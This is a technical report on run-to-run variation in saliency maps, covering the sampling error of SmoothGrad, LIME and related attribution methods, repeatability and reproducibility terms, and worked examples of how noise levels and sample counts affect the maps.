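# Why saliency maps change between runs: random sampling in SmoothGrad and similar methods, and how users respond

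## Saliency maps and the ways they can vary

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, scores each pixel or feature of an input by how much it mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heatmap. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a classifier, such as relying on a photo's background instead of the object, and lenders or hospitals can offer them to people as explanations for decisions. Several of the best-known attribution methods, the procedures that produce these maps, use random numbers, so they can give a different map each time they run, even on the same model and input.

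Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) give an example in *SAM*. They used a photo from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The image classifier ResNet-50 labels this photo "match stick" with a probability of 0.535. They explained the prediction several times with LIME, a method that hides random parts of the picture and records how the probability changes. They kept every setting at its default except the random seed, the number that determines a random number generator's sequence of draws. Each seed produced a different heatmap, though the model, photo and probability stayed the same.

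Explanations of tabular data can also vary between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the input features, to explain a credit model's high-confidence refusal of a loan. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the most important features, while a rerun ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The two runs had no top-three features in common, so an applicant who wanted to improve her chances would have taken different advice from each. This case is probably not typical, since Hwang and colleagues found that for the same kind of model on the same credit data, the leading feature kept first place in about 96 to 97% of runs.

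### From a score to a heatmap

The simplest saliency map for an image is a gradient. An image classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Let S(x) be the score of one class, where x is the image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The gradient ∂S/∂x is a list of the same length, and each entry is the rate at which the score would change if only the corresponding number increased slightly.

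For example, if a model's score is S = 3a − 0.5b, the gradient is 3 for a and −0.5 for b, whatever their values. This means that a matters more and that raising b lowers the score. A deep network is far from linear, so its gradient changes from one image to the next and describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the current image.

The numbers then have to be turned into colours, and the way this is done affects the picture more than one might expect. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) discusses several choices. Gradients can be negative, and it is unclear how to interpret the sign, since a dark ball on a bright background can have negative gradients where a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. For ImageNet photos, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues got clearer pictures by dropping the sign. A few pixels also tend to have gradients far above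 the rest, which can leave the map almost entirely black, so they cap the values at the 99th percentile. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. This makes the map look sharper, but a pixel with the value 0 always gets 0 in the map. If black is 0, a black ball is therefore invisible in the map however much the classifier depends on it.

None of these steps involves chance. Two people who choose differently will still get different heatmaps from identical gradients.

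### Methods with and without a random step

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats an attribution method as a function that takes a model and its prediction and returns a heatmap. Many methods also depend on a random seed, so a fuller description is A(f, x, h, s), where f is the model, x the input, h the settings and s the seed. A method is stochastic if s affects the result and deterministic otherwise.

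SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME use random samples because the exact calculations would be too large. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues propose, replaces the gradient at one image with an average of gradients over slightly altered copies of it, and nobody can compute that average exactly in a space with so many dimensions. An exact SHAP calculation needs 2^(d−1) combinations of features for each of d features, or 32,768 per feature for the 16 features in the credit data. LIME hides some of an image's patches, and with 50 patches there are about 10^15 ways to do so.

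The target map of such a method is the map it would return with unlimited samples. The map from one run is M = T + e, where T is the target map and e is the sampling error. A second run with the same model, input and settings has the same T but a new error, so the two maps differ by e₁ − e₂, which does not depend on T. A visible difference between runs therefore shows that at least one of the maps contains sampling error. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because runs can agree whether or not T was worth estimating.

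The target T also depends on the settings. SmoothGrad has a different target at each noise level, and SHAP has a different one for each choice of background data, the examples it uses to fill in features treated as absent. Bansal and colleagues count the random seed as a hyperparameter (adjustable setting), along with others such as the size of the patch that a method slides across the image. This grouping is reasonable from the user's side, since either setting can change the heatmap. However, a new seed changes only the error in the estimate, not what the method estimates, as a new patch size does.

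The table covers the common methods, most of which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) survey in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division into two groups, classing Integrated Gradients and LRP as deterministic, and LIME and sampled versions of SHAP as stochastic.

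| Method | How it scores pixels or features | What it draws at random |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each input value | Nothing |
| Grad-CAM | Combines a network layer's internal feature maps, weighted by gradients, and enlarges the result to image size | Nothing |
| Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline | Averages gradients at evenly spaced points between a baseline, such as an all-zero image, and the input | Nothing |
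| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) | Passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer | Nothing |
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over noisy copies of the input | The noise in each copy |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the outputs for copies with parts hidden | Which parts to hide in each copy |
| Sampled SHAP | Estimates each feature's average effect when it joins different sets of other features | The sets of features, the background data, or both |
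| RISE | Averages many masks, weighted by the class score of the masked image | The masks |

Some methods in the table are random only in certain versions. Integrated Gradients becomes random if the user averages over several randomly chosen baselines, and some versions of SHAP, particularly those for decision trees, need no sampling. Both gradient methods and methods that hide parts of the input can be random or deterministic. SmoothGrad uses gradients and is random, while the old occlusion method is deterministic because it slides a grey square across the image in a fixed pattern.

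### Five sources of difference

Two heatmaps of what seems to be the same prediction can differ because of the method's random draws, rounding in parallel hardware, a retrained model, a small change to the input, or a different attribution method. This report is about rerun variation, the difference caused by the random draws alone when the model, input and settings stay the same. People often confuse the other four kinds of variation with it, partly because the differences look much the same whatever their cause.

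Rounding is the most technical source of variation and usually the smallest. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can affect the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and for some operations the order in which it combines the partial sums changes from run to run, so even a plain gradient can differ in its last digits. This is usually invisible in a heatmap, but a user who fixes the seed and still gets slightly different numbers may well blame the attribution method. The user may sometimes be right, because one seed does not always control every random draw. Hwang and colleagues report that in Kernel SHAP, a widely used sampling-based method, the seed for choosing sets of features has no effect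 when the software samples those sets.

Retraining variation is easier to mistake for rerun variation, because researchers use the word "seed" for both. It is the difference between explanations of the same input when a model is retrained with a different random order of examples and, often, different random starting weights. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes attribution maps as unstable across seeds, meaning training seeds. In the match-stick example, the seed belongs to LIME and the network never changes. Retraining variation also occurs with deterministic explanation methods. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) isolates it by fine-tuning 200 language models with different seeds and explaining them with LRP, which adds no randomness of its own.

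Hwang and colleagues point out that stability studies commonly rerun the whole pipeline, including training, and report one figure for the total spread. They propose giving the model and the explainer separate seeds and varying one at a time, although the faulty seed in Kernel SHAP prevents them from tracing every explainer difference to a particular draw. Separating the two sources is useful because two equally accurate models may depend on different features. Both maps could then be right, and drawing more samples would not make them agree.

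Small changes to the input can change a gradient map considerably. Smilkov and colleagues gradually shifted an image towards a copy with added noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient. The method has no random step, so each of those images has exactly one gradient map. Resizing a photo or saving it again as a JPEG also changes the input, so the gradient map can change even if the photo looks the same.

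With SmoothGrad, this sensitivity to small input changes is closely connected to variation between reruns, because the method's random draws are themselves small changes to the input. If the gradient were the same at every noisy copy, all runs would agree regardless of which copies they drew. A plain gradient map can be sensitive to the input without varying between reruns. It may change when the photo's file changes, but rerunning the method on the same file gives the same map every time, apart from rounding.

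Different algorithms can also give conflicting explanations for the same model and sample, as Dembinsky and colleagues note. One reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that eight well-known methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all in effect fit a simple model to the complicated one near the input, but differ in what counts as near and in how they measure the fit. The methods therefore have different target maps and would still disagree with unlimited sampling. This disagreement can be hard to tell apart from variation between reruns when a change of settings looks like a technical detail. For instance, SHAP users can replace randomly drawn background data with a compressed summary of the whole dataset. Hwang and colleagues found that reruns then differ much less, but part of this apparent gain in stability comes from the summary defining a different target.

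### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for agreement under the same conditions and under changed ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same quantity, made within a short time using the same procedure, observer, instrument and location. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement when conditions such as the observer, instrument or laboratory have changed, and NIST adds that a valid statement of reproducibility must specify the changed conditions. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a French teaching page on metrology, places intermediate precision between the two. This term covers measurements made at one location over a long time, during which operators or calibrations may change.

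A saliency method has poor repeatability if its maps vary a lot between runs when the model, input, method, settings, software and machine stay the same and only the random draws change. Running the method twice with the same fixed seed doesn't test repeatability, because the second run reuses the same draws. Reproducibility would cover variation between analysts, computers or implementations of the same method. Variation from retraining the model is harder to classify. If the goal is to learn what this particular model depended on, a retrained model is a new object, and neither term applies. If the goal is to learn which part of an X-ray points to disease, the model is more like a measuring instrument, and retraining it is a change of conditions.

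The terms for measurement error also apply to saliency maps. NIST defines random error as one result minus the mean of infinitely many measurements under repeatability conditions, and systematic error as that mean minus the true value of the quantity. Sampling error corresponds to random error. The match is exact for a plain average such as SmoothGrad's, because the mean over infinitely many runs equals the target map. If the target map misrepresents the model, it has something like a systematic error, which more samples do not reduce.

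Machine-learning papers use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" more loosely than metrologists do. Schiller and colleagues measure "repeatability" as the similarity of explanations across seeds, which sounds like the metrological sense. But they study explanations of a model's uncertainty, using models in which some parts are switched off at random for every prediction, so their measure mixes randomness in the model with randomness in the attribution method. They treat repeatability as part of "consistency", the requirement that identical inputs should have identical explanations. Bansal and colleagues say that an explanation needs to be "reproducible", but one of their tests changes only LIME's seed, which a metrologist would call a test of repeatability. The difference could mislead readers in medicine, because the committee that publishes the international vocabulary of metrology lists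 medical scientists among the people its definitions are for (JCGM, 2012).

In machine-learning paper checklists, "reproducibility" usually means that someone else can run the published code and get the published numbers. In response to such a checklist, *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025), a paper on explanations in formal logic, reports a fixed seed of 0. It also reports that some randomness remains, because a standard Java data structure may return its elements in a different order. By NIST's definitions, this remaining randomness concerns repeatability, since it could occur on one machine with one operator.

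## How SmoothGrad works and why two runs differ

Plain gradient maps tend to show bright dots scattered over the image, with no obvious connection to the object in it. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the dots come from the structure of the networks. Many image classifiers consist largely of weighted sums and ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score of such a network is like a surface made of many small flat facets. The gradient is constant on each facet and jumps at the creases between them, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the jumps small. The gradient at a single image may therefore depend a good deal on which facet the image lies on. If so, averaging the gradients at many nearby images should give a more meaningful map.

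This was a conjecture, and the dots could also be accurate if the network relies on scattered pixels. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether gradient noise reflects real features of the model or a weakness of the method.

### Adding noise and averaging

SmoothGrad has four steps:

1. Add a random number to every colour value of the image, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
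2. Compute the gradient of the class score at this noisy image.
3. Repeat both steps n times, with new noise each time.
4. Average the n gradients, entry by entry.

SmoothGrad computes the map M(x) = (1/n) Σ g(x + εₖ), where g is the gradient of the class score, εₖ is the noise in the k-th copy and the sum runs from k = 1 to n. This takes n gradient computations instead of one.

The user chooses the noise level σ and the number of samples n. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a share of the pixel range, so 10% noise on a scale from 0 to 255 means σ = 25.5. They advise 10 to 20%, which seemed to balance the sharpness of the map against the structure of the image, though the best level varied between photos. With 10% noise, they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the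 map for a photo of a dog settled at around 50 to 70 samples with 20% noise. Some users take fewer samples. For example, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports maps made with 20.

All these judgements are by eye, because nobody has a correct map to compare with. Smilkov and colleagues looked through a random sample of 200 photos and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, especially where the object had a uniform background. They also applied the same averaging to other gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, which makes a deterministic method random.

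### What the average estimates

SmoothGrad's target map is the expected gradient under noise, T(x) = E[g(x + ε)].

In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) break the method into two operations. The first is mollification, which blurs a rough function by averaging it under a smooth bump called a kernel. The second is Monte Carlo integration, which estimates the blurred gradient from random samples. They prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for any n, and that it approaches the target as n grows. The target depends only on the kernel, but how fast the estimate approaches it depends on the distribution of the samples. SmoothGrad uses the same normal distribution for both, so σ affects both the target and the error. In principle, a method could keep SmoothGrad's kernel but draw samples from another distribution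 and reweight them, which would give the same target map with a different sampling error.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that T is the exact gradient of a different model, whose score for each image is the original model's average score over noisy copies of that image. So T, SmoothGrad's target, describes this blurred network exactly and the network that the developer trained only approximately. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites work by Seo and colleagues that seems to contradict this by concluding that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. But for a plain average of signed gradients, Sarpong and Commey's result follows from ordinary calculus, so Seo and colleagues probably use "smooth" in a stricter sense.

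*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) shows that T can also be computed without gradients. For a given feature, it equals the covariance between the feature's noisy value and the model's output, divided by σ². The paper also shows that a version of LIME for continuous data, which uses only the model's outputs, has the same target. If the two methods use the same noise distribution and produce different maps, the difference is entirely sampling error.

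### The error at one pixel

Let s be the standard deviation of one pixel's gradient across noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from n independent draws. Their sum has variance n·s², so their average has variance n·s²/n² = s²/n, and the standard error of the pixel's value is s/√n. Two runs have independent errors, so the difference between their values for that pixel has a standard deviation of √2·s/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many, for example 5,000 instead of 50.

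Maps seem to settle at around 50 samples because the noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, but a separate run can still produce a visibly different map. Suppose a developer watches the average build up and compares the map at 50 samples with the map at 100. The 100-sample map includes the first 50 gradients, so the typical change at a pixel is s/√100, half the typical difference between two separate runs of 50.

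A related method, VarGrad, maps the variance s² of the same noisy gradients that SmoothGrad averages. Sarpong and Commey describe it as highlighting the features whose gradient is locally unstable. Dividing each value in the VarGrad map by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of SmoothGrad's value at that pixel.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that C·(G/δ)²·ln(d/p) samples are enough to get within a distance δ of the target map with a failure probability of at most p, where G is the largest possible gradient, d the number of features and C a constant. This number grows only with the logarithm of d, so larger images increase it slowly. In their experiments, far fewer samples were enough, and at about 100 the maps from SmoothGrad and their version of LIME nearly coincided. But those experiments used small networks with at most 15 input features. Larger networks may well need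 more samples, since *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites measurements in which gradient noise increases with a network's depth.

### An example with an exact answer

A single ReLU, with score f(x) = max(0, x), is simple enough to work out by hand. Its gradient is 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, so each noisy gradient is 1 if x + ε is positive and 0 otherwise. The target is the probability that x + ε is positive, Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. SmoothGrad turns the sudden step from 0 to 1 into a gradual rise, with values of 0.16 at x = −σ, 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.84 at x = σ.

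At x = 0, each noisy gradient is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its standard deviation s is 0.5. With 50 samples, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√50 = 0.071. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is a fifth of the true mean of 0.5.

Now suppose the model adds two of these functions, one per pixel. The first pixel is at 0, with a target of 0.50, and the second is at 0.126σ, with a target of 0.55, so the second matters slightly more. With 50 samples and independent noise, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of √((0.25 + 0.2475)/50) = 0.10, twice the true gap of 0.05. SmoothGrad therefore puts the pixels in the wrong order in about 31% of runs, with ties broken at random, and two runs give different orders about 43% of the time. With 800 samples, the true gap is two standard errors. The order is then wrong in about 2% of runs, and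 two runs give different orders about 4% of the time.

In a real network, neighbouring pixels feed many of the same units, so their gradients are not independent as they are in the example. The pixels' order is more stable than in the example if their gradients rise and fall together as the noise changes, and less stable if they move in opposite directions.

### How similar two whole maps are

The same reasoning gives the correlation between two complete maps. Let A be the variance of the target map T across its pixels, which is large when the target has strong contrasts. Let B be the average of s² over all pixels. The two runs give M₁ = T + e₁ and M₂ = T + e₂. Their errors are independent and have mean zero, so the covariance between the maps comes only from T and is A on average. Each map has a variance of about A + B/n. For a map with many pixels, the expected correlation is therefore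 about A/(A + B/n).

The table uses B/A = 25, which is an illustrative value and not a measurement.

| Samples n | Correlation between two runs | Correlation of one run with the target map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2,500 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The values in the last column are the square roots of those in the middle column. They are higher because the target map has no error of its own. Each run is therefore closer to the target than to another run.

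A user can also calculate B/A from two runs as n(1 − r)/r, where r is their observed correlation. If two runs with 50 samples each correlate at 0.8, B/A is about 12.5, and a correlation of 0.9 would take about 113 samples per run. The ratio depends on the image and the network. Bansal and colleagues found, for example, that SmoothGrad maps made with different sample sizes agree less for ordinary networks than for networks trained to withstand adversarial changes to the input.

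### How the drawing changes the visible difference

The steps that turn the numbers into a heatmap can make two runs look more alike or less alike than they are.

Taking the absolute value of the average hides changes of sign, so a pixel with a value of 0.05 in one run and −0.05 in the next looks identical in both maps. The absolute value also brightens pixels whose positive and negative gradients cancel out. Their true average is 0, but the absolute value of the estimate averages about 0.8 standard errors, so they look faintly bright and fade only as the number of samples grows.

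Some versions of SmoothGrad take the absolute value of each noisy gradient before averaging. Sarpong and Commey, who write the method this way, note that the result is no longer the gradient of a smoothed model. Its sampling error can also be very different. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, each noisy gradient is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signed average has an expected value of 0 and a standard error of 0.14 with 50 samples. If the absolute value is taken first, every draw gives 1, so all runs agree on an average of 1 because the gradients differed only in sign.

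Capping the map at the 99th percentile gives the top 1% of pixels, about 500 in a 224 by 224 image, the same brightest colour, which hides any changes in their order between runs. Without a cap, the largest value sets the map's brightness scale. If that value is 10 in one run and 14 in another, a pixel with a value of 5 in both drops from 50% to 36% brightness, and the second map looks darker almost everywhere.

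If a program shows only pixels above a cutoff, a tiny difference between runs can make a pixel appear or vanish. Using more samples reduces the number of pixels close enough to the cutoff for this to happen. But if a pixel's average converges to exactly the value of a fixed cutoff, the pixel has a roughly even chance of appearing in each run, however many samples are used.

Two saliency maps can correlate fairly highly and still have poor top-k overlap, which is the share of features that both maps place among their k most important. If pixel values in both maps are normally distributed, two maps that correlate at 0.67 share only about 44% of their brightest tenth of pixels, and two that correlate at 0.95 share about 78%. Real maps often have a few extreme pixels, so the exact figures will differ, but someone who looks only at the highlighted pixels should expect more disagreement than the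 correlation suggests.

### What the noise level does to the target

A larger σ does more than change the error. In the ReLU example, take a pixel at x = 0.5, where the plain gradient is 1:

| Noise level σ | Target value | Standard error with 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.065 |

With more noise, more samples fall on the other side of the crease, which moves the target away from the plain gradient and makes runs differ more. This is consistent with the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, in which explanations converged with fewer samples when σ was smaller. But a small σ also brings back the jagged gradient that SmoothGrad was meant to smooth. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the target map changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of change in the input, so the guarantee that similar images get similar maps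 weakens as σ shrinks.

Changing the noise level σ can reverse the ranking of two pixels. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) treats the score as a mixture of slow and fast waves. Taking a gradient amplifies the fast waves, while averaging over noise suppresses them. Together, the two effects multiply the size of a wave of frequency ω by ω·exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is largest at ω = 1/σ. SmoothGrad therefore favours patterns at a scale set by σ.

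For instance, let the score be sin(a) + 0.5·sin(5b), with pixels a and b both at 0. The plain gradient is 1 for a and 2.5 for b. With σ = 0.1, the SmoothGrad targets are 1.0 and 2.2, so b still matters more. With σ = 0.5, they are 0.88 and 0.11, so a matters much more. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that such a reversal can occur with SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages squared gradients.

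The recommended noise levels are also larger than the original argument seems to require. Smilkov and colleagues wanted to average out fluctuations between images that look the same to a person, but 10 to 20% noise is plainly visible. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found that this much noise is enough to push images across the decision boundary, the border between predicted classes, and significantly lowers classification accuracy. They hypothesise that SmoothGrad works partly because some noisy copies land near that boundary, where the score changes most steeply, and their own method builds on this idea. If they are right, the map describes what separates the predicted class from neighbouring classes more than how the model behaves right around the photo.

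Noise may also move features within the map. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on explaining weather forecasts, argues that noise can shift and deform the attribution pattern in networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of an input influence each other. It objects that earlier theory treats noise as changing only the strength of the attribution at each location. Averaging shifted patterns blurs them, and more samples would only make the estimate of that blurred average more precise.

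### Samples outside the pixel range

Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so it can push pixel values outside the range a real image can contain. A pure white pixel is already at the top of that range, so half of its noisy values exceed it, however small σ is. With 20% noise, a mid-grey pixel leaves the range in only about 1% of draws. Zhou and colleagues added 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet photos, with 50 samples each, and found that about 12.6% of the noisy pixel values were out of range. Every photo was affected.

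They regard gradients at these impossible values as meaningless and call what those gradients contribute "inherent noise", because more sampling does not remove it. The name is slightly misleading, since this contribution is part of the target map.

The proposed remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, σ. At the recommended setting, σ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, divided by 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, σ is 0.22 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.045 for a dark pixel at 0.1. A pixel at either end of the range gets no noise, though its gradient still varies with the noise on the other pixels. If every pixel value in an image were at one end or the other, AdaptGrad would add no noise and return the plain gradient.

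Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that AdaptGrad may leave more of the original gradient noise in the map. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the nearer limit of the pixel range restricts the added noise in both directions, even when the other limit is far away. AdaptGrad did produce more concentrated maps, with a sparseness score of 0.561 on the VGG16 network, against 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. A concentrated map is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, and none of their four measures compares one run with another. AdaptGrad also addresses only the range of pixel values, and a photo covered in speckles is unlike the training photos even if every value is valid.

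### Noise on the weights

NoiseGrad, proposed by Bykov and colleagues, perturbs the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies each weight by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1, computes a map with the altered network, and averages the maps from M such networks. The user increases the noise until accuracy loses about 5% of its advantage over guessing. For a ten-class model with 90% accuracy, where guessing gets 10%, accuracy would drop to 86%.

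FusionGrad combines this with SmoothGrad by adding noise to both the weights and the image, each at half its usual level. Both kinds of noise add sampling error, but with M altered networks and N noisy images for each, the error from the weights shrinks only as M grows. If a user increases N from 10 to 1,000 but keeps M at 10, runs will still differ because each run draws its own ten networks.

Bykov and colleagues report that ten samples are enough for NoiseGrad and FusionGrad. They tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto photo backgrounds, where the location of the relevant pixels is known. The share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell on the right area rose from 0.73 for the plain gradient to 0.83 for SmoothGrad, 0.83 for NoiseGrad and 0.84 for FusionGrad. Stability under small input changes improved more. On a measure where lower is better, SmoothGrad scored 0.059, NoiseGrad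 0.022 and FusionGrad 0.015. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how closely two ten-sample runs agree on a large photo. NoiseGrad and FusionGrad also estimate an average over networks that nobody has deployed, which is further from the original model than what SmoothGrad estimates.

### Smoothing and retrained models

SmoothGrad adds variation between reruns, but it can reduce the variation that comes from retraining the model. In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photos and compared their maps for the same test images. They used 15% noise and 100 samples.

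Smoothing raised the structural similarity of the two networks' maps, a measure of how alike two images look, from 0.163 to 0.227. It also doubled the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map, measured as a share of all pixels in either set, from 0.061 to 0.122. The maps shared roughly 60 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and 110 after it, so most of the top pixels still differed between the two networks.

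The effect also appeared with different training recipes and in most comparisons between network designs. For the plain gradients of two newer designs, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, however, structural similarity stayed at 0.201, while the overlap of the top pixels still rose. For Grad-CAM maps, which were already very similar, structural similarity fell from 0.872 to 0.846.

Sampling error probably makes the benefit look smaller than it is. Each smoothed map comes from only 100 draws, so part of the remaining difference between the two networks' maps may come from random sampling. With the illustrative B/A of 25, maps from two runs on the same network would correlate at only 0.8.

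Smoothing reduces fidelity, which Ye and Farnia define as closeness to the unsmoothed map. They prove an upper limit on this loss that grows in proportion to σ, and in their experiments the loss rose steadily with σ. Their limit on the instability caused by training data falls as σ grows, but stability alone is a poor reason to choose a high noise level, since a blank map would be perfectly stable. Their definition of fidelity also assumes that the plain gradient is the right standard. If the gradient's scattered dots are accidents of the facets, as Smilkov and colleagues suspected, some of the measured loss doesn't make the map worse.

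Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ according to the purpose of the map. A developer who wants to know why a particular network misclassified a photo needs a map that closely reflects that network, including its quirks. A researcher who uses networks to find out which part of a retinal scan indicates anaemia is better served by a pattern that persists when the network is retrained, and can accept more smoothing to get it.

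## Random sampling in LIME, SHAP and RISE

SmoothGrad needs a model's gradients, while LIME, RISE and the general-purpose versions of SHAP need just its output. They therefore also work on decision trees and on models available only through a web service. They hide parts of the input, usually at random, record how the output changes, and estimate each part's importance from many trials.

### How LIME explains an image

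Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a complicated classifier by fitting a linear model to its outputs near one input. With the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the image version works as follows:

1. Divide the image into d superpixels, which are patches of adjacent pixels with similar colours.
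2. Toss a fair coin for every superpixel, and hide those that come up tails by filling each with its own average colour.
3. Run the model on this altered copy and record the class score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n copies (1,000 by default).
5. Give copies with fewer hidden superpixels more weight, and fit a linear regression that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible.
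6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

Given the same superpixels, two runs differ only because of the random coin tosses in step 2, since the later steps are deterministic. A superpixel's coefficient estimates how much the score rises when that superpixel is visible, averaged over different combinations of visible and hidden superpixels elsewhere in the image.

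For text, LIME hides words instead of superpixels. For a table, it draws new values around those in the row.

### Why the coefficients are unstable

Let τ be the standard deviation of the scores around the regression's predictions. If all copies had equal weight, the standard error of a coefficient would be about 2τ/√(n − d). With τ = 0.2 and 50 superpixels, this is 0.013 for 1,000 copies and 0.057 for 100. The error is large when n is only slightly larger than d, because the regression has to estimate d coefficients from n scores. Using more copies takes longer, however. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of the image network Inception.

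Using many superpixels also weakens the signal. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), because a superpixel changes the output only when the other p − 1 are visible. They confirmed this on a handwritten digit with five runs of 1,000 copies. The table adds the standard errors for such a detector, assuming equal weights and many more copies than superpixels.

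| Superpixels covering the shape | Coefficient of each | Copies showing the whole shape, out of 1,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 250 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 62 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 4 | 0.004 |

With eight superpixels, the explanation depends on about four copies. In roughly 2% of runs, no copy shows the whole shape, so every coefficient is zero. Real classifiers are less strict than this detector, but they can also require several parts of an object to be visible at once.

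Coin tosses also rarely produce copies close to the original. About 5% of copies hide a fifth of the image or less when there are 10 superpixels, but only about one in two billion do when there are 100. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives nearby samples more weight, but this helps only if there are nearby samples. The procedure described in their paper would produce some, because it also draws the number of visible parts at random. The image software uses only coin tosses, so with 100 superpixels, about 95% of copies hide between 40 and 60 of them, and their weights range only from about 0.67 to 0.34.

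Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, tested LIME on a photo that a classifier labels "hyena" with a probability of 99.46%. They divided the photo into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and used 1,000 copies per run. As the number of superpixels grew, the scores of the copies varied less and the coefficients became small and nearly uniform, so the map no longer showed a clear region. Each map was already an average of ten runs, so the main cause is probably that the coefficients LIME was estimating had become uninformative, rather than sampling error.

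Theory is little help in choosing n. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as n grows, but the number of copies they show to be sufficient rises with d⁷, where d is the number of superpixels. Doubling d therefore multiplies the number of copies by more than 128. The number also includes the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. At the default ν of 0.25, this factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Their experiments suggest that far fewer copies can be enough in simple cases.

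Correlated features contribute to variation between runs less directly. LIME randomly keeps or hides each superpixel independently, and for tables it normally samples each column separately, so features that are correlated in real data vary independently in the samples. Some sampled rows therefore combine values that rarely occur together, and the model's output for those rows may be erratic, which raises τ. A model trained on two nearly interchangeable columns may also rely on both about equally, in which case sampling error determines which one gets the larger coefficient.

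Sampling correlated features together would avoid the odd combinations but make the features' separate effects harder to estimate. In a regression on two features with a correlation of 0.9, each coefficient has 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times the variance it would have if the features were uncorrelated, because few samples change one feature without the other.

Showing only a short list of features makes small changes more visible. If the fifth and sixth largest coefficients are nearly equal, they can easily swap ranks between runs, as two nearly equal pixels can in a SmoothGrad map. A user who is shown only the top five features then sees one feature replace another, though both coefficients may have changed only slightly.

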